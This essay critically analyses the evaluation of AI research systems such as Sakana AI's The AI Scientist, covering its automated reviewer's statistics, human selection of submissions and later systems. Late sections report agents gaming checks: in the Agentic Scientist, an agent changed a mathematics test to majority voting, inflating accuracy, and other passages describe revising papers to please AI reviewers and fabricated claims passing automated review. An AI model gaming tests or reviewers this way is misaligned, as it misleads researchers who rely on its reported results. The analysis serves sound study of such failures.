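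A straight line fitted to the scores by release date has an R² of 0.517, so release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The group reports a P value below 0.00001.

That P value can't come from the 13 averages. For n points with correlation r, the usual test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

A line fitted to 13 points with an R² of 0.517 (r = 0.72) would have a P value of about 0.006 (t = 3.4). At that correlation, a P value below 0.00001 requires at least 30 points, so the group probably fitted the line to individual papers or reviews.

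Several papers by one model are not independent evidence about release dates. If Claude Sonnet 4 happens to suit The AI Scientist's prompts, all six of its papers benefit, but they represent only one model. A P value of 0.006 would still make luck an unlikely explanation, though the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

### Scores by computing budget

The second comparison used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout and varied the number of experiment nodes. A node is one attempt at an experiment, with its code, results and plots. The budgets were 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes, each split equally between the main experiments and the follow-up tests of individual design choices. These budgets exclude the two earlier stages, in which The AI Scientist gets its code working and tunes it.

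Lu and colleagues reused the same main experiments for every budget. For the smaller budgets, they picked the best of the first 2, 4 or 8 nodes and ran the follow-up tests from there. Each budget produced six papers, again from three ideas, and the Automated Reviewer reviewed each paper five times. Average scores ranged from about 3.2 to 4.0 and were higher at larger budgets.

The group calculated its error bars from 30 scores per budget, but five scores of one paper mostly measure the same thing. If σ_p is the standard deviation of quality between papers and σ_r is the random variation between reviews of one paper, the variance of the average is

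σ_p²/6 + σ_r²/30

More reviews shrink only the second term. Suppose σ_p is 0.8 points and σ_r is 0.5, about what Vasu and colleagues measured when GPT-5.5 reviewed the same papers repeatedly. The standard error of each budget's mean is then about 0.34, twice the 0.17 we would get by treating the 30 scores as independent. A gap of 0.8 points between the smallest and largest budgets would be 1.7 standard errors of the difference instead of 3.3. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because all four budgets share the same ideas, so differences between ideas partly cancel. But three ideas are a small sample of the research that The AI Scientist could do.

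Larger budgets could also raise scores through luck. The system chooses the best node partly by its performance figures, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than the best of a few. If all the nodes were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of 2 would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 would average 1.77. The paper would then report a more impressive result even though the method was no better. The AI Scientist can repeat experiments with different random seeds, which should expose some of these lucky results.

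### Scores by writing model

The group also published average scores for the template-based mode, in which one model generates the ideas, edits the code and writes the paper. The tests covered diffusion models, small language models and grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has learned its training examples. The table shows the o4-mini reviewer's averages, with the GPT-4o reviewer's 2024 averages in brackets.

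| Writing model | Diffusion | Language modelling | Grokking | Finished papers, from 154 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.97 (3.82) | 2.89 (4.05) | 3.40 (3.44) | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 (3.70) | 2.60 (3.25) | 2.67 (2.92) | 43 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 2.61 (3.32) | 2.63 (3.21) | 2.81 (3.13) | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.30 (2.30) | 1.16 (2.31) | 1.11 (2.00) | 66 |

On the NeurIPS scale, 1 means "very strong reject", 2 "strong reject" and 3 "reject". Claude's typical paper is therefore a clear rejection, and Llama's scores close to the worst possible. The highest score any paper received was a 5, for one of Claude's papers on grokking. Lu and colleagues treat a 4 by conference standards as roughly borderline for a workshop, though they note that there is no exact conversion.

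Nearly all these differences are between one kind of rejection and another, which the main validation, limited to accept-or-reject verdicts, didn't test.

The two sets of scores appear to cover the same papers, because the numbers of ideas and the costs match, and the newer tables include at most four fewer papers for any model and area. The o4-mini reviewer's average score was lower in all twelve cases, by a mean of 0.71 points, even though it accepts more human-written papers than the GPT-4o version did.

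Both reviewers rank Claude first and Llama last in every area. The correlation between their scores across the twelve averages is 0.89, but it falls to 0.39 without Llama's three. Both give Llama's papers much lower scores, but their scores for the other models' papers match far less closely.

The averages also leave out ideas that never became papers. GPT-4o often failed to produce a document that compiled, and it finished about half as many papers as DeepSeek Coder. The two models tie at an average of 2.70 over finished papers. If every unfinished idea counted as a 1, DeepSeek would average 1.87 and GPT-4o 1.47. Zhang and colleagues argue that any such comparison must include the number of attempts and how researchers select among them. They cite OpenAI's o1-preview, which reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts at a set of data science competitions, but in 34.1% of the competitions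 when it had eight attempts at each.

### Constant and growing bias

The average score for papers by model m can be written as

S_m = Q_m + B_m

where Q_m is the papers' true average quality and B_m is the reviewer's average error on them. The difference between a new and an old model is then

S_new − S_old = (Q_new − Q_old) + (B_new − B_old)

If the reviewer overrates all AI-written papers by two points, the score differences between models or computing budgets are still correct. The trend can therefore be real even if the scores themselves are far too high.

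The best feature of the group's design is that it uses a single reviewer for every paper, because AI reviewers' scores can differ by more than the effects the group measured. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon gave five AI-written papers an average of 5.4 out of 10, and Meta's Muse Wonder gave the same papers an average of 4.1. That 1.3-point gap is larger than the range of scores in the computing experiment.

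Lu and colleagues also read the papers themselves and judged Claude's the best, GPT-4o's second and Llama's the worst. Claude's papers also scored highest and Llama's lowest, but DeepSeek's scored higher than GPT-4o's in two of the three areas. The researchers knew the scores and don't describe a blind comparison, so their judgment provides only modest support for the scores.

The bias doesn't cancel out if it grows from one model to the next. AI reviewers sometimes favour machine-written text, and newer models may produce more of what these reviewers favour. In the experiment by Vasu and colleagues, AI reviewers also commented more positively on a paper's methodology, theory and contribution when it was worded confidently than when it was worded cautiously, although the research was the same. A model that learned to write confidently could raise its scores without running a better experiment.

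*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested 22 models on identical papers. The more capable models were better at judging whether a research question was still open, but their ordinary answers departed further from those judgements. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 open questions to be unstudied, yet only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. A model's prose can therefore reflect its judgement less accurately even as that judgement improves, although these particular errors would not inflate a paper's claims, because they make research sound less new.

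Some faults, such as fabricated citations, can be counted without a reviewer. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the share of citations that were fabricated fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini. But the study also compared two generations of Anthropic's Haiku models and concluded that a newer model in the same family does not always cite more accurately.

Lu and colleagues write that they varied The AI Scientist's "core model" between points on the release-date chart, and their methods section mentions the chart when discussing code generation. If they changed only the model that writes the code and used the same one for every manuscript, more persuasive writing can't explain the template-free trend. If they also changed the model that writes the manuscripts, more persuasive writing could explain some or all of the trend.

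### How to separate writing from research

A crossed experiment would show how much of the increase in scores comes from writing. An old and a new model would each write up both its own experiment records and the other's.

| | Old model writes the paper | New model writes the paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model's experiments** | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| **New model's experiments** | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The ordinary comparison would show a rise from 3.0 to 3.8, and the other two cells show that 0.6 points of it come from the writing and 0.2 from the experiments. The template-free system suits this test because it passes a summary of the experiments to the writing stage and lets users choose a different model for each stage. A version of the test that needs less computing would have one model rewrite all the existing papers in the same style before the Automated Reviewer scores them again.

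Neither test would show whether the higher-scoring experiments are valid, since an undetected error would remain after the rewriting. Specialists would have to examine and score the papers and code without knowing which model produced them. The group could then subtract the specialists' scores from the Automated Reviewer's and check whether the difference is larger for newer models. If that difference varies by about one point from paper to paper, reliably detecting a half-point increase between an old model and a new one would take about 63 papers from each.

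### The "scaling law" and the forecast

Sakana AI describes the release-date trend as "a clear scaling law". In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a formula that predicts a model's error from a measured quantity, such as its size or the amount of computing used to train it. Researchers typically fit the formula over several orders of magnitude of that quantity, then use it to predict a larger model's performance before training it.

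The release-date chart doesn't show a scaling law because release date doesn't measure scale. Models released a year apart differ in size, data and training methods all at once. Models released at about the same time can also perform very differently. The four models in the template-based tests came out within about ten weeks in 2024, and the newest, Llama 3.1, scored 1.7 to 2.3 points below Claude. The chart's list of models includes neither Llama nor DeepSeek. The computing experiment is closer to a scaling law because the number of nodes is measurable, but it has only four points and covers only an eightfold range.

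Sakana AI writes that the trend "strongly implies" that future versions of The AI Scientist will be substantially more capable as models improve and computing gets cheaper. This forecast assumes that models will keep improving. Lu and colleagues support that assumption with separate evidence that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. The chart adds some evidence that better models lead to higher-scoring papers, but it doesn't show how long that will continue or when the papers would reach the standard of a main conference.

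### How people judge research by newer models

The newest models in the chart date from mid-2025, so later work offers a partial check on the forecast. The clearest progress is in mathematics, where software can verify a proof without relying on a reviewer's score. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports OpenAI's computer-checked proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. About ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took another 17. The proof is far beyond anything The AI Scientist had produced, and it supports the general direction of the forecast.

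For experimental AI research, the evidence is more mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) took two human-written papers and asked their authors to review AI agents' attempts at the same research. They gave the attempts 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both, citing poorly motivated experiments and a lack of new contributions. They also found the writing impenetrable, and one called it "dense and heavily hedged". That counts against the idea that newer systems always write more persuasively. AI reviewers tend to mark down hedged prose, so their bias could even work against such papers.

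*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models across release dates, though on research proposals rather than finished papers. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 AI-written proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source | Release date | Overall | Soundness | Presentation | Expected success |
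|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 22.5 | 13.5 | 30.2 | 35.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 57.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | 35.6 | 39.6 | 56.3 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | July 2026 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 75.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 70.8 | 46.9 |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 42.5 | 43.8 | 59.4 | 48.4 |
| Human papers | – | 49.5 | 49.8 | 62.5 | 70.7 |

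People also rated the 2026 models higher on average than the 2025 models on every measure. But presentation rose by about 22 points and expected success by only 11. The 2026 models averaged slightly above the human papers on presentation but were still 17 points below them on expected success. This pattern is consistent with writing improving faster than the research behind it.

The study had only 16 proposals per model, and most of the models were small and inexpensive. The reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their ratings.

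An AI judge would be a poor substitute for the people in such a study. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had active researchers make more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-generated research ideas, then tested 14 models as judges. The models' preferences persistently differed from the researchers', especially on feasibility.

A direct test of the forecast would therefore need human reviewers. The group could run The AI Scientist on a 2026 model with the three original ideas, then send the old and new papers to the same reviewers without revealing which were which.

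## What the reviewer selects and what people select

Comparing models by their average scores doesn't require selecting individual papers, but submitting to a workshop does, and people chose the three submissions. Lu and colleagues don't describe the Automated Reviewer as having any part in that choice, although reviewing is the last step in The AI Scientist's workflow and they report the program's assessments of all three papers.

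### Who decides at each step

Several choices come before a finished paper, and different judges make them. The table covers the template-free mode, which produced the workshop papers.

| Choice | Who or what decides | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Is the idea new? | A language model with a literature search | Papers found through the search |
| Which experiment should the system build on next? | GPT-4o | Performance figures, training behaviour and plots |
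| Which experiment goes on to the next stage? | A language-model evaluator | All the end points of the current search |
| Which ideas, experiments and drafts go forward for the workshop? | The group's researchers | Fit with the workshop, the code and the formatting |
| How good is the finished paper? | The Automated Reviewer | The paper's text |

The template-based mode has a similar novelty check. A language model prompted to be "a harsh critic for novelty" searches up to ten times, reads the abstracts of the top ten results each time and decides whether the idea is new. The model also rates its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, feasibility and novelty. It gave the idea behind "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" a 9 and two 8s, while the Automated Reviewer gave the finished paper a 5 and rejected it.

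The judges that choose between experiments have the code and results, which the Automated Reviewer never receives. But they only compare attempts at the same idea, so the one they choose may still be poor.

For the workshop, the researchers added three rounds of selection of their own. They first chose ideas that matched the call for papers and that current language models could realistically carry out. They then dropped experiments whose code crashed or didn't test the hypothesis. Finally, they checked the drafts for missing citations, broken or duplicated figures, unclear legends and the wrong length. Yutaro Yamada, Robert Tjarko Lange and Shengran Hu read many of the generated papers and checked code to make these selections.

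| Submission | Ideas | Experiments | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for recombining what a network has learned (scored above the threshold) | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The researchers chose one idea, one experiment and one write-up for each of the three submitted papers, from a total of 161 ideas, 30 experiments and 37 write-ups.

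People also influenced what was in the pool. The workshop encouraged papers on real applications, so the group changed the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture and public health. They also picked datasets from Kaggle, a data-sharing site, because the system can't easily prepare such data itself. From 136 ideas, they chose the one that suited their pest dataset.

The researchers' selection used information that neither the workshop reviewers nor the Automated Reviewer had, but it wasn't a full audit. In the paper that scored above the threshold, 57% of the test examples were repeated from the training set. Either the code check missed this overlap or the researchers found it and submitted the paper anyway. Lu and colleagues don't say when they discovered it.

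### Did the filtering only save money?

Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering didn't affect what The AI Scientist can produce. They write that without filtering, the system would have produced the same papers and many others, at a greater total cost.

Nobody edited the three manuscripts, which is a good answer to the objection that people became their authors by choosing them. By contrast, in an experiment with Carl, another AI research system, people wrote the related-work sections and edited other parts before submission.

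The argument is less convincing as a defence of the success rate. To be sure of producing the same paper without filtering, the system would have had to give all 25 ideas the same treatment as the chosen one. It would have written 600 manuscripts if the 24 write-ups covered all eight experiments, or 4,800 if they all described the chosen experiment, and someone would then have had to find the right one. Even if every write-up of the chosen idea were equally good, a manuscript picked at random would have only a one in 25 chance of being about that idea.

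Some of the other 24 ideas might also have led to good papers, but nobody sent those papers to the workshop's reviewers. The one success in three submissions therefore reflects the combined performance of The AI Scientist and its human selectors. The system's own success rate could be much lower, and the study gives no way to estimate it.

A fully automatic version would need a program to do the selecting, and the Automated Reviewer is an obvious candidate. The group could test it on its 37 existing write-ups. If the program's highest scores went to the three papers that people chose, it could perhaps have replaced those people at the last step. It would help less with the earlier steps, because it can't check the code and its form has no question about whether a paper suits a particular workshop. Its scores for write-ups of the same experiment would also mostly reflect differences in the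 writing.

### Finding good papers in a weak pool

The Automated Reviewer's accept verdicts would be a poor way to choose papers from a large, mostly weak set. As calculated earlier, if only 5% of the set deserves acceptance, fewer than one in ten of the papers the program accepts would deserve it.

The table extends the calculation to other pools, to the stricter prompt from the design tests, and to a human committee with the NeurIPS 2021 error rates. It uses the Automated Reviewer's error rates on the older ICLR papers. Each entry is the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance.

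| Good papers in the pool | Automated Reviewer | o4-mini told to reject when unsure | Human committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 5% | 9% | 15% | 13% |
| 20% | 32% | 45% | 41% |
| 35% | 50% | 64% | 60% |

A human committee with its usual error rates would also choose mostly weak papers from the 5% pool. Conferences avoid this problem partly because authors discard many bad ideas and failed experiments before submitting. The workshop study's researchers did the same for The AI Scientist when they filtered its output early on.

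These figures hold only if error rates stay the same as the pool gets worse. Very weak papers may be easier to reject, but a polished paper with an undetectable flaw might be harder.

The program could still save people time. In a pool of 1,000 papers with 50 good ones, it would reject about 530, including only eight or nine good ones. Researchers could then read just the other 470, which would contain five-sixths of the good papers.

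Ranking the papers by score might work better than accepting or rejecting them. On the bell-curve model used earlier, about four of the ten highest-ranked papers would deserve acceptance, or three with the 2025 error rates. Ten papers chosen at random would contain one good paper about half the time. The estimate for the top ten assumes that scores still separate good papers from weak ones at the top of the range, which the main validation doesn't test. Ties could also be a problem, because scores in the template-based tests were bunched near the bottom of the scale. A ranking might need the average of the five separate reviews to tell many of the papers apart.

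### Review scores as feedback

In the 2024 design, the archive that The AI Scientist uses when generating new ideas could include review scores. Lu and colleagues write that the reviews also help the system select its best ideas for "publication" in this archive.

A loop like this could steer the system toward topics worth pursuing, but also toward topics the reviewer overrates. If GPT-4o gave high scores to any paper with a new network design, for example, the archive would gradually fill with new designs whether or not they worked. Optimizing for the score would mostly affect the choice of topic, though, because a single number per paper offers little guidance on how to rewrite a manuscript.

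It's unclear how much this happened in practice. The group wrote that the process could repeat "in principle", and the idea-generation prompt in the 2026 supplement lists earlier ideas without mentioning review scores. This feedback may therefore have had little or no effect on the finished papers.

The 2024 paper also says that a review can be used to improve the project itself, but in its step-by-step account the system stores the idea with its review and starts again without making revisions. Vats and colleagues summarise the design in the same way, and note that the later template-free version uses criticism from an image-reading model to improve its figures. This check is separate from the Automated Reviewer.

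### Revising a paper to please its reviewer

Feedback has more effect when a system can revise the same paper repeatedly. AppliedScientist, built by Vats and colleagues, does this with papers written by people. They gave it 30 ICLR papers with public code, 25 rejected and five accepted as borderline cases. Over five rounds, an AI agent could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the manuscript, but it had to keep the paper's central contribution.

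An AI reviewer read each new manuscript without seeing earlier versions or scores. The agent remembered everything, and the reviews it received included the overall score. In the main version of the experiment, the first round used the original human reviews and the other four used the AI reviewer's.

The researchers also scored these papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose reviews the agent never saw.

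| Reviewer | Average score, original papers | Average score, best revisions | Papers scoring at least 6, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppliedScientist's own reviewer | 5.37 | 6.53 | 12 and 30 of 30 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 5.50 | 6.15 | 3 and 19 of 30 |

The gain was 1.16 points with the reviewer that guided the revisions and 0.65 with the outside one. If a point means about the same on both scales, a little over half of the improvement also appeared in the outside reviewer's scores. The rest may come from changes that the first reviewer's scoring favors. Some of the shared gain may not reflect better papers either, because two AI reviewers may favor the same features.

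Using each paper's best revision also makes the gains look larger. Vats and colleagues publish their own reviewer's scores, round by round, for ten randomly selected papers. Those papers averaged 5.3 before revision and 5.8 after the last round, a gain of 0.5 points. If we take the highest-scoring revision of each paper instead, the average is 6.6 and the gain is 1.3. One paper started at 5 and then scored 3, 6, 4, 5 and 5. The revision that scored 6 may really have been better, or the reviewer may have scored it too high.

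It's also unclear how the researchers chose the best revisions for the Stanford average. If they used the ones their own reviewer scored highest, the Stanford scores are a fair outside check. If they used the ones the Stanford reviewer scored highest, lucky scores inflate that gain too.

As a control, the researchers had the agent revise the papers using the same general instruction in every round, which was to criticise its own work. Their own reviewer's scores improved much less with this instruction than with fresh reviews. But they didn't run the Stanford reviewer on the control papers, so its scores suggest that the guided papers improved but don't show that the reviewer's guidance was better than self-criticism.

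When a reviewer points out a missing comparison, running it can improve both the research and the score. AppliedScientist resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, weak evidence or unclear writing. It resolved only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty, which is unsurprising because the agent had to keep the central contribution.

The researchers checked the prior work cited in the remaining novelty objections and found it relevant in every case they could verify. In two cases, though, the reviewer had cited an earlier preprint of the same paper as evidence that the work wasn't new, and the researchers counted these objections as valid. No revision could have removed them, so a system that takes every objection seriously could waste a lot of effort on objections like these.

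The greater danger is that a reviewer can't tell whether the work was done. AppliedScientist's reviewer, like the Automated Reviewer, reads only the manuscript, so it could score a convincing description of a made-up experiment as highly as a description of a real one. AppliedScientist's agent does run experiments, but the reviewer's score alone doesn't reward it for running them correctly. ScientistTwo's second round of revisions, described earlier, suggests that scores from the reviewer guiding a system can keep rising after scores from another reviewer have stopped.

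### Rubrics in the Agentic Scientist

Sakana AI's newer system relies on more checks before the paper is finished. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to The AI Scientist built around coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs with little supervision. Before each experiment, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a set of rubrics, which are specific requirements the work has to meet. A second agent carries out the plan and has to supply evidence for each requirement.

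For example, one project tried to train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network. A rubric prohibited the agent from using backpropagation in a hidden form. A high score obtained that way would not have shown whether the project's idea worked.

Other agents check the work at later points. One reviews the design of each newly drafted task, and another checks that the search tests and final tests use separate data. In every round of revision, an auditor compares the paper's numbers and conclusions with the experimental records. Lange and colleagues cite an audit of two earlier research systems in which a language model found flaws far more reliably from code and logs than from the paper alone. That is a good reason to build these checks into the system instead of leaving them to a reviewer that sees only the text.

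During the search, a new program replaces the best one so far if it passes the evaluation program's correctness check and gets a higher score. Lange and colleagues treat this separately from whether the program meets all its rubrics, so a program could fail a rubric and still replace the best one.

Rubrics also can't catch violations of unwritten rules. In one set of experiments, the system had to improve the training of a language model on mathematics problems. In two of three runs with a coding program called Pi, the agent also changed the test. It had the model answer each problem several times and take the majority answer, although the original test allowed only one attempt. Reported accuracy rose without any improvement in training. The task instructions didn't require the test to stay fixed, so neither the rubrics nor the evaluation program flagged the change. The researchers found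 it when they checked the programs by hand.

### What the new system uses the Automated Reviewer for

The Agentic Scientist still uses the Automated Reviewer, with five o4-mini reviews and an area chair, but only to score finished manuscripts. Lange and colleagues call the score a proxy for how good a paper looks to a reviewer, not evidence that the science is fully correct. Their version includes an example review in the prompt, unlike the final version in the *Nature* study. Adding one example made no clear difference in the design tests, so the earlier validation probably still roughly applies.

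The researchers used the scores to compare 14 combinations of models and coding programs on five research tasks, for a total of 70 papers. As in the *Nature* study, newer models tended to score higher. After ranking the papers within each task, the researchers found a correlation of 0.44 between a paper's score and how well its method had performed in the final tests. The correlation was positive on four tasks and close to zero on the fifth.

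AI-written papers with better results tend to get higher scores, although performance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. This is useful new evidence, because the original validation didn't cover scores on AI-written papers. But the reviewer reads the results in the paper, so it may just be rewarding good numbers. The correlation doesn't show that it can detect numbers that are wrong or that come from a changed test.

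Lange and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer's scores to select papers that illustrated what the system had discovered. For each task, they highlighted the highest-scoring of the 14 papers, breaking ties by final performance. In the paper selected for one task, learning better methods for training networks, the new method performed close to chance on one of the two final test datasets. Most of its small lead there came from a single run in which the comparison method failed. The paper might still deserve the top score if it reported this honestly, but the score would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of success.

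Lange and colleagues warn that systems can overfit to reviewer scores, as they can to any other metric. They recommend adding reviewers from several model families, independent attempts to reproduce the results, and final tests that researchers set before the search begins. They also cite a study by Gaddipati and colleagues in which experts reviewed ten AI-written papers that an automated review pipeline had accepted. In 59% of their reviews, the experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The pipeline wasn't necessarily Sakana's, but the study shows that automated review can let such claims through.

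Sakana AI again relied on people when it submitted one paper for outside review. The paper, from the project on training without backpropagation, went to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference. The researchers had chosen the topic, written the first rubrics and checked the results. Before submission, they edited the manuscript, adding text equal to 17.5% of its original length and deleting 10.7%. They changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one to say that the two perform about equally. They also removed citations that didn't support the text and added the missing reference to the original work on the method.

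The three conference reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted the paper for a talk. The argument that filtering only saves money wouldn't apply to this paper, because without the researchers' corrections the system would have produced a different manuscript that overstated a result and didn't credit the method's inventor.
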